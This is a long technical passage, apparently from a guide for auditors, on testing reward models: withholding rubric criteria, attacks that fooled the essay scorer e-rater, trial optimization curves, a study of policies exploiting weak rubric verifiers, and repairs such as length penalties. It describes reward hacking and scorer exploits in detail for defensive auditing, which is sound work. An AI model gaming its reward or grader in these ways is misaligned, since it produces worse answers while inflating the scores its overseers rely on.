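Suppose γ = 0, α = 1, and students initially answer half of each kind of item correctly. Later they answer 80% of the ordinary items and 60% of the audit items correctly. In log-odds, the gains are 1.39 and 0.41. If the audit items are trustworthy, proficiency rose by 0.41 and preparation made the ordinary items easier by 0.98. An analyst who trusted the ordinary items instead would conclude that proficiency rose by 1.39 and the audit items became harder by 0.98. The data fit both accounts equally well, so the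 conclusion depends on having a good reason to trust the audit items.

Log-odds also allow fair comparisons between items near the ceiling and items in the middle. A rise from 90% to 95% is about as large in log-odds as a rise from 50% to 68%.

*Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains* (Koretz and McCaffrey, 2005) explored this kind of analysis on NAEP's eighth-grade mathematics items from 1990 to 2000, comparing five states with large gains and five with small ones. An auditor can apply it to a rubric by calculating each criterion's gain in log-odds over training and subtracting the average gain on held-out criteria. The criteria with the largest remainders are the most likely to have been coached, and reading 20 responses that meet each one will often show how.

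### Objections to the method and to the diagnosis

Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick (2010) responded in *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments*, a short comment in the same journal. Koretz and Béguin had themselves acknowledged that audit items take up space in the test, that designers have to identify patterns that may be very subtle, and that every official involved benefits from higher scores, which an audit can only leave unchanged or lower. They conclude that the method needs a change in policy or a party with no stake in the gains. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest when they audit their own rewards.

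Phelps, in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, disputes that high stakes cause score inflation. In 1987 a physician, John Jacob Cannell, found that elementary students in every state were scoring "above the national average." Researchers have often cited this as evidence that high stakes inflate scores. Phelps points out that only one of the tests carried official consequences. Schools could read the questions in advance, reuse the same test for years and score it themselves. Phelps blames lax security, and found that inflation was, if anything, associated with low stakes.

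This is a good argument against using Cannell's data to show that stakes cause inflation. Narrow teaching could still be harmful, though, and the wider gaps for students near the cutoff in New York are some evidence that it is. For a reward model, both explanations call for the same precaution, because a held-out criterion is useless once it has leaked, whatever the motive.

### Inviting people to fool the scorer

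Attackers can try things that the writers of audit items didn't think of. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for applicants to graduate school, invited attacks on its essay-scoring program, e-rater. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues asked writing specialists, linguists, language-testing experts and software experts to write essays that the program would score higher or lower than they deserved. Human readers also scored the essays.

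NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a statement by American English teachers opposing such programs, summarizes the results. The readers' scores were within one point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater's were within one point of theirs only 65% of the time. Its scores were more often too high than too low. It gave the top score of 6 to some essays that people scored very low. Some of these repeated whole paragraphs, and others used key phrases from the question but agreed with its argument instead of analyzing it. E-rater scored essays with subtle transitions or many literary allusions too low.

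Scores on ordinary essays would have given little warning of e-rater's weaknesses. In *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores*, Monaghan and Bridgeman (2005) report that on one of the GRE's two essay tasks, a later version's scores agreed with a human reader's as often as a second human's did. But some students seem to have found the weaknesses without being invited to look for them. In a companion chapter, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali found that essays on that task from mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human readers. They suggest that coaching schools had students memorize long passages of generic, grammatical text.

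After the 2001 study, ETS added flags that send repetitive essays straight to human readers, according to Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014). Other attacks still worked. In 2014 Les Perelman and three undergraduates took four weeks to build BABEL, a program that turns one to three keywords into a long, meaningless essay. One that earned a 6 from e-rater included the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that 16 of 38 such essays scored 6. Fourteen of those were between 950 and 999 words long, close to the 1,000-word limit. Perelman had lengthened essays by combining two and shuffling their paragraphs.

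Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) tested a weaker attack in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies*, a study of tricks that raise a score without improving the writing. As Perelman describes it, they replaced 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer ones, and scores rose only modestly. BABEL used such words throughout and added length, so the small effect of the weaker attack does not set an upper limit on how much a stronger one can raise scores.

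ETS then developed a flag for BABEL's essays, but it did not stop e-rater from rewarding long words. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), who built the flag, concede that developers "almost certainly will not think of everything" and rely partly on outsiders to find weaknesses. Perelman objects that students could not run BABEL during an exam anyway, but any student can memorize long words and write more. The newer e-rater also still gave BABEL essays high scores, with about 75% of one set of 20,000 receiving a 5.

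Language models now score essays, and they are much better than e-rater at following meaning, so gibberish may no longer earn high scores. But Ravindran and Choi (2025), both at ETS, say that the robustness of these newer scorers to deliberate attack is still poorly understood. The e-rater results show that higher agreement with people on ordinary essays doesn't establish that robustness.

### Choosing which criteria to withhold

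An auditor can adapt Koretz and Béguin's design to a rubric reward by keeping some criteria out of training and checking whether the policy meets them anyway. Every withheld criterion makes the reward narrower, so the auditor should never withhold the only one that protects against a serious danger. When the criteria concern doses, for example, the training rubric can cover most medicines and the audit can cover the rest.

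The 35% of the medical blueprint that no component covers is already held out. Criteria written for those cells work as content audit items and show whether training has shifted the model's effort away from that content.

In the rows that the reward covers, the auditor can withhold about a fifth of the criteria from training, choosing them at random within each row so that the trained and held-out criteria are comparable. The same criteria must stay withheld throughout training, because if training drops different criteria at random each time, the policy will eventually earn reward for all of them.

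Some held-out criteria should test a trained requirement in a different form, as style audit items do. If the rubric criterion is that the answer "states when to seek emergency care," the held-out version might be that a reader could tell from the answer whether this patient needs to go to the hospital tonight. A stock sentence at the end of the answer would satisfy the first criterion but not the second.

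Because a preference model has no criteria to withhold, the auditor can write criteria for each row of the blueprint and have experts or a separate judge apply them to the policy's responses.

Suppose an audit of the medical reward gives these invented results:

| Criteria | Met before training | Met after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| Held out, in covered cells | 50% | 72% | 22 |
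| Held out, in uncovered cells | 50% | 42% | −8 |

The 8-point difference between the first two gains suggests coaching, and the fall in the last row suggests reallocation. Weighting the two held-out gains by the blueprint gives the best estimate of the real improvement:

0.65 × 22 + 0.35 × (−8) = 11.5 points

The policy did improve, but by less than half as much as the 30-point gain on the trained criteria suggests.

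If each percentage comes from 500 independent judgments, the difference between two gains has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the apparent coaching could be chance. With 2,000 judgments, the margin is about 4 points. The judgments should also cover dozens of criteria, since New York's trials could detect little with only four or six items per student.

### Keeping held-out criteria secret and replacing them

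Held-out criteria can influence training even if they never enter the reward, probably most often through model selection. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints that all meet the held-out criteria 60% of the time, and measures each with 500 judgments. The best-scoring checkpoint will appear to meet the criteria about 64% of the time, purely by chance. A developer who keeps the best checkpoint, trains it further and selects again is also applying optimization pressure to the held-out criteria, though more slowly than training does.

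The auditor should therefore divide the criteria into two sets. The developer can use the first set to compare checkpoints and settings, and should treat it as part of the training process. Someone outside the training team keeps the second set sealed and applies it once, to the model the developer has already chosen. That person records every use of the second set and reports the gain for each row of the blueprint, but not the criteria or the individual judgments.

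Three other leaks are easy to overlook. A language model that writes new training rubrics may have received the sealed criteria as examples. Responses with graders' comments attached may end up in fine-tuning data. A reference judge that scores the policy during training may have sealed criteria in its prompt. Searching the training data and every judge's prompt for the criteria's exact wording catches the simplest cases, but not paraphrases.

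Sealed criteria stop providing independent evidence once the developer acts on the results. For example, if the developer learns that the policy has stopped asking clarifying questions and changes the reward to fix this, the criteria on clarifying questions can be moved to the training rubric, and the auditor needs new ones for the next audit. The auditor could adapt Koretz and Béguin's rotating design by preparing several blocks of criteria at the start, measuring the reference policy on all of them, and opening one per training round.

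Each time, at least one block should be written after reading the latest policy's responses, because a policy's habits are hard to predict before training. The same judges should then score the old and new policies' responses in one shuffled batch, so that stricter judging isn't mistaken for a worse policy.

### Briefing the attackers

The people who attacked e-rater had different kinds of expertise, and a reward model needs a similar mix. For the medical reward, a useful group might include two clinicians, two engineers who have trained models on rewards, a professional writer and a patient. Each gets the same brief:

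- the written statement of what the reward should measure, with the blueprint, the training rubric and the scoring formula
- the reference policy's answers to 20 prompts, with their scores
- a first task, to write answers that score higher than these but would serve the patient worse
- a second task, to write answers that experts would prefer but that score lower
- a fixed number of scored attempts, such as 200
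- a request to write down why each attack should work before seeing its score

Attackers need the rubric and the scores, but not the sealed criteria. A policy in training gets feedback on every response, so testing with attackers who have to guess would make the reward look safer than it is.

Experts who can't see the scores then compare each attack with the reference policy's answer to the same prompt. An attack succeeds only if the reward and the experts disagree in the intended direction. The experts should also judge some ordinary answers in the same batch, so that the auditor can compare how often the reward agrees with them on ordinary answers and on attacks. ETS's 65% is much more informative beside the 92% for human readers.

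A language model can attempt many more attacks than people can. It starts from an answer with a known fault, such as a wrong dose, and may change anything except the fault. It gets a new score after each edit and keeps editing until the faulty answer scores higher than a correct one or the attempts run out. A program or a second model has to check that the wrong dose is still there, because correcting it is the easiest way to raise the score from a good reward model. The attacking model should come from a different family than the judge, to avoid shared blind spots.

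The auditor should report how many attempts each attack took and how much of the answer it changed, then test every successful edit on 100 new prompts. During training, the policy is likely to learn an edit that raises the score on most of them, as extra length does with e-rater, but it has little to learn from an edit that works on only one prompt.

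## Running a trial optimization

Two hundred attempts by an attacker will expose some of a reward's weaknesses, but a training run samples far more responses and reinforces those that score well. Before the real run, an auditor can optimize a policy against the reward on a small scale and have independent judges compare its responses with the starting policy's. This costs much more than running a benchmark, so developers often rely on benchmark accuracy instead.

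### What benchmark accuracy predicts

A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and responses with agreed rankings. A model's accuracy is the share of these rankings that its scores reproduce. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran an early test of whether accuracy predicts the results of optimization. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels at random for each. Every model took a turn as the true measure of quality, with the other nine as imperfect proxies for it. For each of the 90 pairs, they calculated

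share of gain = (quality after optimizing the proxy − starting quality) / (quality after optimizing the true measure − starting quality)

If optimizing the true measure raises quality by 2 points and optimizing the proxy raises it by 1.5, the proxy's share of the gain is 0.75. The rank correlation between this share and accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies.

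Random flips probably make accuracy look more useful than it is, because training can exploit an omission much more easily than noise.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark and tested more reward models on it. Across 113 of them, accuracy correlated 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling on tasks such as math and following instructions. Accuracy predicted the results of PPO much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same initial policy with each of 17 reward models, starting from an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores as far apart as 49.8 and 68.5 raised that average to about 60. But some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, apparently because they came from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for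 successful training.

Accuracy is even less informative when all the candidates are good. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse training results. In *R-Align* (2026), the language-model judges all scored between 73% and 76% on one benchmark, and their accuracy correlated only 0.37 with the quality of the policies trained using them. A narrow range weakens any correlation, but a developer choosing among good candidates faces the same narrow range. A score that also checked the judges' reasoning correlated 0.95 with policy quality.

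*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than benchmark scores. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the policy tended to get higher scores by writing longer responses. Shang and colleagues tried weighting each ranking error by how much it would harm training. This usually predicted results better than plain accuracy, but the correlation could still be weak.

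### Why an accurate reward can be a poor teacher

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a policy usually writes one of four answers to a prompt, with true quality of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 ranks every pair correctly, but training on those scores only weakly pushes the policy toward the best answer.

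Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance:

reward variance = ½ × average of (r(y) − r(y′))²

Here y and y′ are two independent responses from the policy to the same prompt. The variance is 0.05 for the true scores in the example and 0.000125 for the compressed ones, 400 times smaller. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise quality by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to variance^(−1/3). The bound is therefore about seven times higher for the compressed reward.

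They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using ArmoRM as the true measure of quality. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of data, and also made a compressed copy of the true reward that kept every ranking. The table shows four of the seven rewards:

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
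| Proxy trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed copy of the true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

Optimizing the compressed copy of the true reward improved true quality much more slowly than optimizing less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one proxy worked better than the true reward. With longer training, quality under the proxies leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which should undo much of a uniform compression but would also magnify any noise.

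A reward that hardly moves the policy can look harmless in a short trial, so the trial is informative only if the reward has clearly risen. Reward variance depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's typical answers but nearly equal scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models against four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to another. An auditor should therefore start the trial from at least two reference policies.

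Accuracy still matters. In best-of-n sampling, only the order of the scores counts, so no reward can beat a perfectly accurate one. Optimizing against the public reward model with the highest variance raised that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise to match.

### The curves that started the method

This trial comes from Gao and colleagues, who wanted to measure over-optimization without paying for large numbers of human judgments. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" measure of quality and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

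With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A larger α means faster initial gains, and a larger β means that the reward's errors take over sooner. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

best-of-n: d = α / (2β), where R = α² / (4β)

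reinforcement learning: d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd

For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 point when d = 2, which is 4 nats or about n = 147. It falls back to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β for both methods. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with five times as many parameters gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

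The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave erratically. Gao and colleagues show one proxy's chosen answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 chose "A sponge," which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. An auditor who looked only at this prompt might conclude that more optimization was better.

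The setup used by Gao and colleagues can't reveal a dimension missing from the labels, because the gold model both produces the labels and defines quality. If the gold model ignored drug doses, neither its score nor the score of the reward model trained on its labels would fall when doses were wrong. Gao and colleagues call the gap between the labels and what people actually want the main limitation of their work. A trial meant to find omissions therefore needs judges who can notice what the labelers missed.

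### Why mild optimization may not predict the peak

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The curve then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This is good evidence for the curve in their setting, but it does not show that a few points from a trial with less optimization can locate the peak.

The shape of the curve is uncertain. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Both the reinforcement learning formula and a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fit those results well.

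Suppose an auditor measures a gain of 1.0 at 1 nat and 1.5 at 4 nats. Both formulas fit:

| KL in nats | d | Gain from d(1.25 − 0.25d) | Gain from d(1 − 0.36 ln d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.81 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.00 | 2.10 |

Up to 4 nats, the curves differ by at most about 0.08 points, which is less than the measurement error in most trials. But one peaks at 6.25 nats and the other at about 35. The auditor has to keep optimizing until quality visibly falls, or report only that it had not yet fallen at 4 nats.

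The policy can also find a new way to exploit the reward model partway through training, which a curve fitted to earlier data would not predict. Gao and colleagues did not expect that their models could deliberately manipulate the reward, and they warn that their scaling laws may break down for models that can.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* avoids the problem by reporting the observed peak, the highest gold score at any n up to 8,192. The peak gain grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, which ranged from 600 to 300,000. That 500-fold increase in data only doubles the logarithm, so buying more labels of the same kind is an expensive way to make a reward withstand more optimization. The experiments used a gold model and reweighted samples from a fixed policy, so they do not show whether the pattern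 holds for human preferences or for actual policy training.

### The trial step by step

Before starting, the auditor chooses the prompts and judges and decides how large a decline on each row of the blueprint counts as a failure. The trial then has four steps.

**1. Run best-of-n with increasing n.** For each of 200 prompts, the auditor draws 1,024 responses from the reference policy and scores them with the reward. The winners among the first 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 responses go to the judges, which makes at most 1,200 answers. If a cheap model judge can score every response, the auditor can also average over all possible groups of n. With N responses sorted from the lowest reward to the highest, the response in position i is the winner of a random group with probability

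C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four responses and n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Weighting the judge's scores by these probabilities gives the expected quality with much less noise than a single draw.

**2. The auditor runs short reinforcement learning from at least two reference policies.** Best-of-n can't replace this step, because only training can change how a policy divides its effort. One should be the model the developer plans to train, and another should come from a different model family. The auditor uses the planned method but weakens the KL penalty, so that the trial optimizes further than the real run would. At about ten checkpoints, the auditor saves the policy and records its KL divergence, response length and score on every reward component.

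**3. Independent judges compare the answers.** They see each checkpoint's answer beside the reference policy's answer to the same prompt, in random order and without the rubric or the reward. The auditor should use model judges from families that were not used in the reward or to write its criteria, and should have experts judge a sample too. The judges rate each row of the blueprint as well as overall quality, because a more capable policy can improve overall while getting worse on one dimension.

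**4. Plot reward and quality against KL, separately for each method and policy.** The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the usual pattern, in which the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so neighboring checkpoints are often indistinguishable. The best of ten noisy results also tends to be higher than that checkpoint's true quality, so the auditor should use half of the prompts to find the peak and the other half to measure its height.

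If quality falls for one reference policy but not the other, the auditor should still treat this as a failure of the reward, since the other policy may not have found the exploit yet.

### A full example from Scale AI

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI ran this kind of trial on rubric rewards in 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, they compared two runs that differed only in the model that grades answers during training, which they call the verifier. One run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one.

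A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers on the same rubrics, so any difference between the verifier's reward and the panel's came from the grading. The panel had no influence on training. It is an imperfect standard, since its members scored about 80 for agreement with medical and science experts, on a scale where 100 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini scored about 75, and the strong verifier agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did.

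To measure exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart on 300 test prompts. A criterion is newly credited if the verifier marks it as met at one checkpoint but did not at the checkpoint before. Then

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the verifier newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with a weight of 3, the rate is 30%. This is a conservative estimate because a single dissenting panel member keeps a criterion out of the count.

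| Subject | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Even the first figures are high, because a weak verifier makes mistakes whatever the policy does. The rate would also rise if real improvement stopped, because mistakes would then make up more of the new credits. But the weak verifier's reward kept climbing after the panel's reward had leveled off, so undeserved credit was accumulating. In medicine, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points.

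HealthBench, an outside test, showed the same pattern. The medical policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper's text gives 25%, which doesn't match its table.) The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

The verifiers made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They marked a criterion with several parts as met when the answer met only one part, credited claims that the answer only implied, and accepted a related topic in place of the exact point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in almost the same proportions. A developer who can't use a better verifier could therefore start by splitting compound criteria into separate ones.

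### The self-internalization gap

The exploitation rate requires three expensive models to grade every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs only the policy itself, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write ten responses to each question, and calculate how probable those responses are with and without the rubric:

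gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative, because the policy is more likely to write these responses when it can see the rubric. At a gap of −0.10, each token is on average about 90% as likely without the rubric as with it. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's default responses become more like those it would write if it could see the rubric.

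In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The verifier's reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so it didn't show when the weak-verifier policies stopped improving. Longer answers don't explain the pattern, since answers lengthened most in the weak-verifier runs, where the gap stopped closing.

The gap takes little compute to measure and can be used to decide when to stop a run that has begun to exploit its verifier, but it can't detect an omission from the rubric. A policy that perfectly internalized a rubric without dosage criteria would have a gap of zero, whatever doses it recommended. With the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, although the answers had become worse by another measure.

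### When the rubric and the judges disagree

The other measure was a comparison without rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the panel 500 pairs of medical answers, one from the starting model and one from the model trained with the strong verifier. The panel's three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without them. A weak verifier can't explain this reversal, because the panel applied the rubrics itself.

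Without the rubrics, the judges also rated five dimensions and overall quality from 1 to 7:

| Dimension | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

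The rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria, and 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should include, such as a specific fact or a safety disclaimer. Another 8.6% went to being correct or avoiding something undesirable. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more "include" criteria tended to contain more false claims, but only because they made more claims, since the share of claims that were false hardly changed.

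The same policies showed a smaller decline on HealthBench questions, of 0.24 points in overall quality and 0.42 in factual correctness. The questions themselves are a more likely reason than HealthBench's rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues note that those rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on correctness and things to avoid, but that balance can't explain the smaller decline because they trained the policies on the original rubrics and these ratings used no rubric.

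The study has other limits. All the judges are language models and may share blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. Their account of the cause is correlational, because they didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the decline went away. Later experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* partly tested this, and adding one criterion recovered some of the lost quality.

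The instructions for judging without rubrics also favored the starting model. Judges had to rate conciseness as one of the five dimensions, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medicine, but they penalize almost exactly the ways the trained model's answers had changed. The 78.4% might have been lower with neutral wording.

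### Deciding which side is right

An auditor who gets such a result shouldn't assume that the judges are right because they saw the whole answer. Either the rubric or the judges may be at fault, and the following tests can help to tell which:

- **Reword the judges' instructions.** The auditor removes any sentence that anticipates the suspected problem and repeats the comparison. If the preference disappears, it came from the instructions.
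- **Pad the starting model's answers.** A language model adds true but redundant text until they are as long as the trained model's. If padding alone lowers the overall rating by 0.6 points, a drop of 1.0 can't be entirely about length.
- **Shorten the trained model's answers.** The rewrite keeps every claim, true or false. If the judges still prefer the starting model, they are probably objecting to the content.
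- **Count the errors.** Clinicians check the claims in a sample of both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. This depends less on taste than any overall rating does.
- **Ask experts about the disagreements.** Clinicians compare 100 pairs on which the rubric and the judges disagree, mixed with 50 on which they agree, and explain their choices.

If the clinicians agree with the judges on 80 of the 100 disputed pairs, the rubric is clearly missing something, since the margin of error is about 8 points. The clinicians' explanations suggest what to look for. If they agree with the rubric on 80 pairs instead, the problem is with the judges, and the auditor has to rescore the trial's curves with better instructions or different judges.

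An even split may mean that some clinicians value thoroughness and others brevity. More judging won't settle that disagreement, so the developer has to specify in the statement of the target how much detail a patient should get. The error count doesn't depend on that decision. If the trained model gives more wrong doses per answer than the starting model did, the reward has failed on the row for facts and doses, even if every judge prefers the longer answers.

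## Repairing a flaw and checking the repair

After an audit finds a flaw, the developer changes the reward and usually repeats the test that exposed the flaw. Passing that test is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the developer designed the change to pass it. A policy trained on the new reward will write responses that the test doesn't contain, and it may learn another shortcut.

*Reward Bias Substitution* studies this problem for the simplest kind of repair, which removes one unwanted influence, such as length. The paper is named after a failure in which the policy stops exploiting that influence but drifts toward a related one.

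### Why the targeted bias reads zero

The auditor first lists some features of responses, such as length, expressed confidence and flattery. A regression of the reward on these features across the audit set gives each one a coefficient, which the paper calls its linear reliance. If φ is the list of a response's feature values, the coefficients are

g = (average of φφᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of φ × reward)

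A single-axis mitigation is any change to the reward that brings one of these coefficients closer to zero. The standard version subtracts the feature's estimated contribution:

repaired reward = reward − gᵢ × featureᵢ

If the regression gives 0.3 points per 100 words, a 400-word answer loses 1.2 points. Rerunning the regression on the same data then gives a length coefficient of exactly zero and leaves every other coefficient unchanged. This follows from how least squares works, so it would happen even if length had been a useful sign of quality or the repaired reward trained a bad policy.

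### The possible outcomes

To find out what a repair did, the auditor compares a policy optimized against the original reward with one optimized against the repaired reward. The auditor classifies the repair by how true quality changed and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if it does not help predict true quality among responses that match on all the other features.

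| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Contaminated success is the easiest to mistake for success, because the gain in quality hides the new bias.

Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much or because the feature carried useful information. To tell which, the auditor tries a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction. If any of these gives better quality than the unrepaired reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, weakening the correction won't fix the problem.

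The outcome of a repair can also depend on the audit data used to estimate the coefficient. In one of the paper's simulations, changing only the targeted feature's average in the audit set moved its coefficient from 1.0 to −1.4. The repair was a harmful substitution with the first coefficient and a contaminated success with the second.

### One set of audit scores, four outcomes

Suppose a reward is the sum of length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations, while true quality is accuracy alone. The three are uncorrelated in the audit set, so each has a coefficient of 1. The developer removes length, leaving confidence plus accuracy.

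If the features of the starting policy's answers are jointly normal, optimization with a KL penalty shifts the average of each feature j by

shift = (1/β) × the sum over features k of (weight of k in the reward) × Cov(j, k)

The covariances are those among the starting policy's own answers. Removing length therefore changes the average of feature j by −Cov(j, length)/β.

Take β = 1 and a starting policy whose longer answers contain more caveats and more facts. Length correlates at −0.5 with confidence and at 0.5 with accuracy, while confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. Optimization then gives these averages, in standard deviations above the starting point:

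| Feature | Original reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The repair removed the extra length, but the gain in confidence doubled and a third of the gain in accuracy disappeared. The weight on confidence had not changed, but the original reward's points for length had favored long, cautious answers and so kept confidence down.

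The same repair gives different results with other starting policies:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

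All four cases have the same audit responses, the same two rewards and the same true quality for every audit response. Any score calculated from these, such as ranking accuracy or a win rate, is therefore the same in all four cases and cannot distinguish success from overcorrection, even if the benchmark uses the true reward.

This is essentially the proof in *Reward Bias Substitution*, except that in the paper, length and the second spurious feature are positively correlated, so removing length makes the second feature fall. The paper counts any change in a spurious feature as substitution, even a fall in an unwanted one, so an auditor should report the direction of each change as well as the label.

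The paper acknowledges that the proof works only because the audit set contains no information about the starting policy. If the audit responses do come from that policy, the auditor can weight each one by exp(reward/β) and estimate the result of optimization without any training. However, the paper warns that this estimate is unreliable when the optimized policy favors responses that the starting policy rarely writes. In the numerical example above, 10,000 weighted responses give about as much information about the repaired reward's policy as 1,350 ordinary ones, or as about three when β = 0.5.

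Rankings also don't show changes in the size of the score gaps, and these changes affect training. In the example, removing length reduces the standard deviation of the audit scores from 1.73 to 1.41, so the repair also weakens optimization somewhat. A developer should report the standard deviation before and after the repair, or rescale the repaired reward to match the original standard deviation.

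The paper also proves that a benchmark can identify the outcome if it includes responses from both optimized policies and measures their true quality and every spurious feature. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the averages of these measurements define the outcomes, but it gives developers a clear standard. A trial optimization of the repaired reward should track quality along with at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

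Small drifts can still go unnoticed. With 500 answers from each policy, the margin of error for the difference between policies is about 6 percentage points for a feature that appears in about half the answers.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

The researchers then tested a length penalty in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, for 600 steps of GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was

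score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds. As the penalty increased, the averages moved as follows:

| Measure | From | To |
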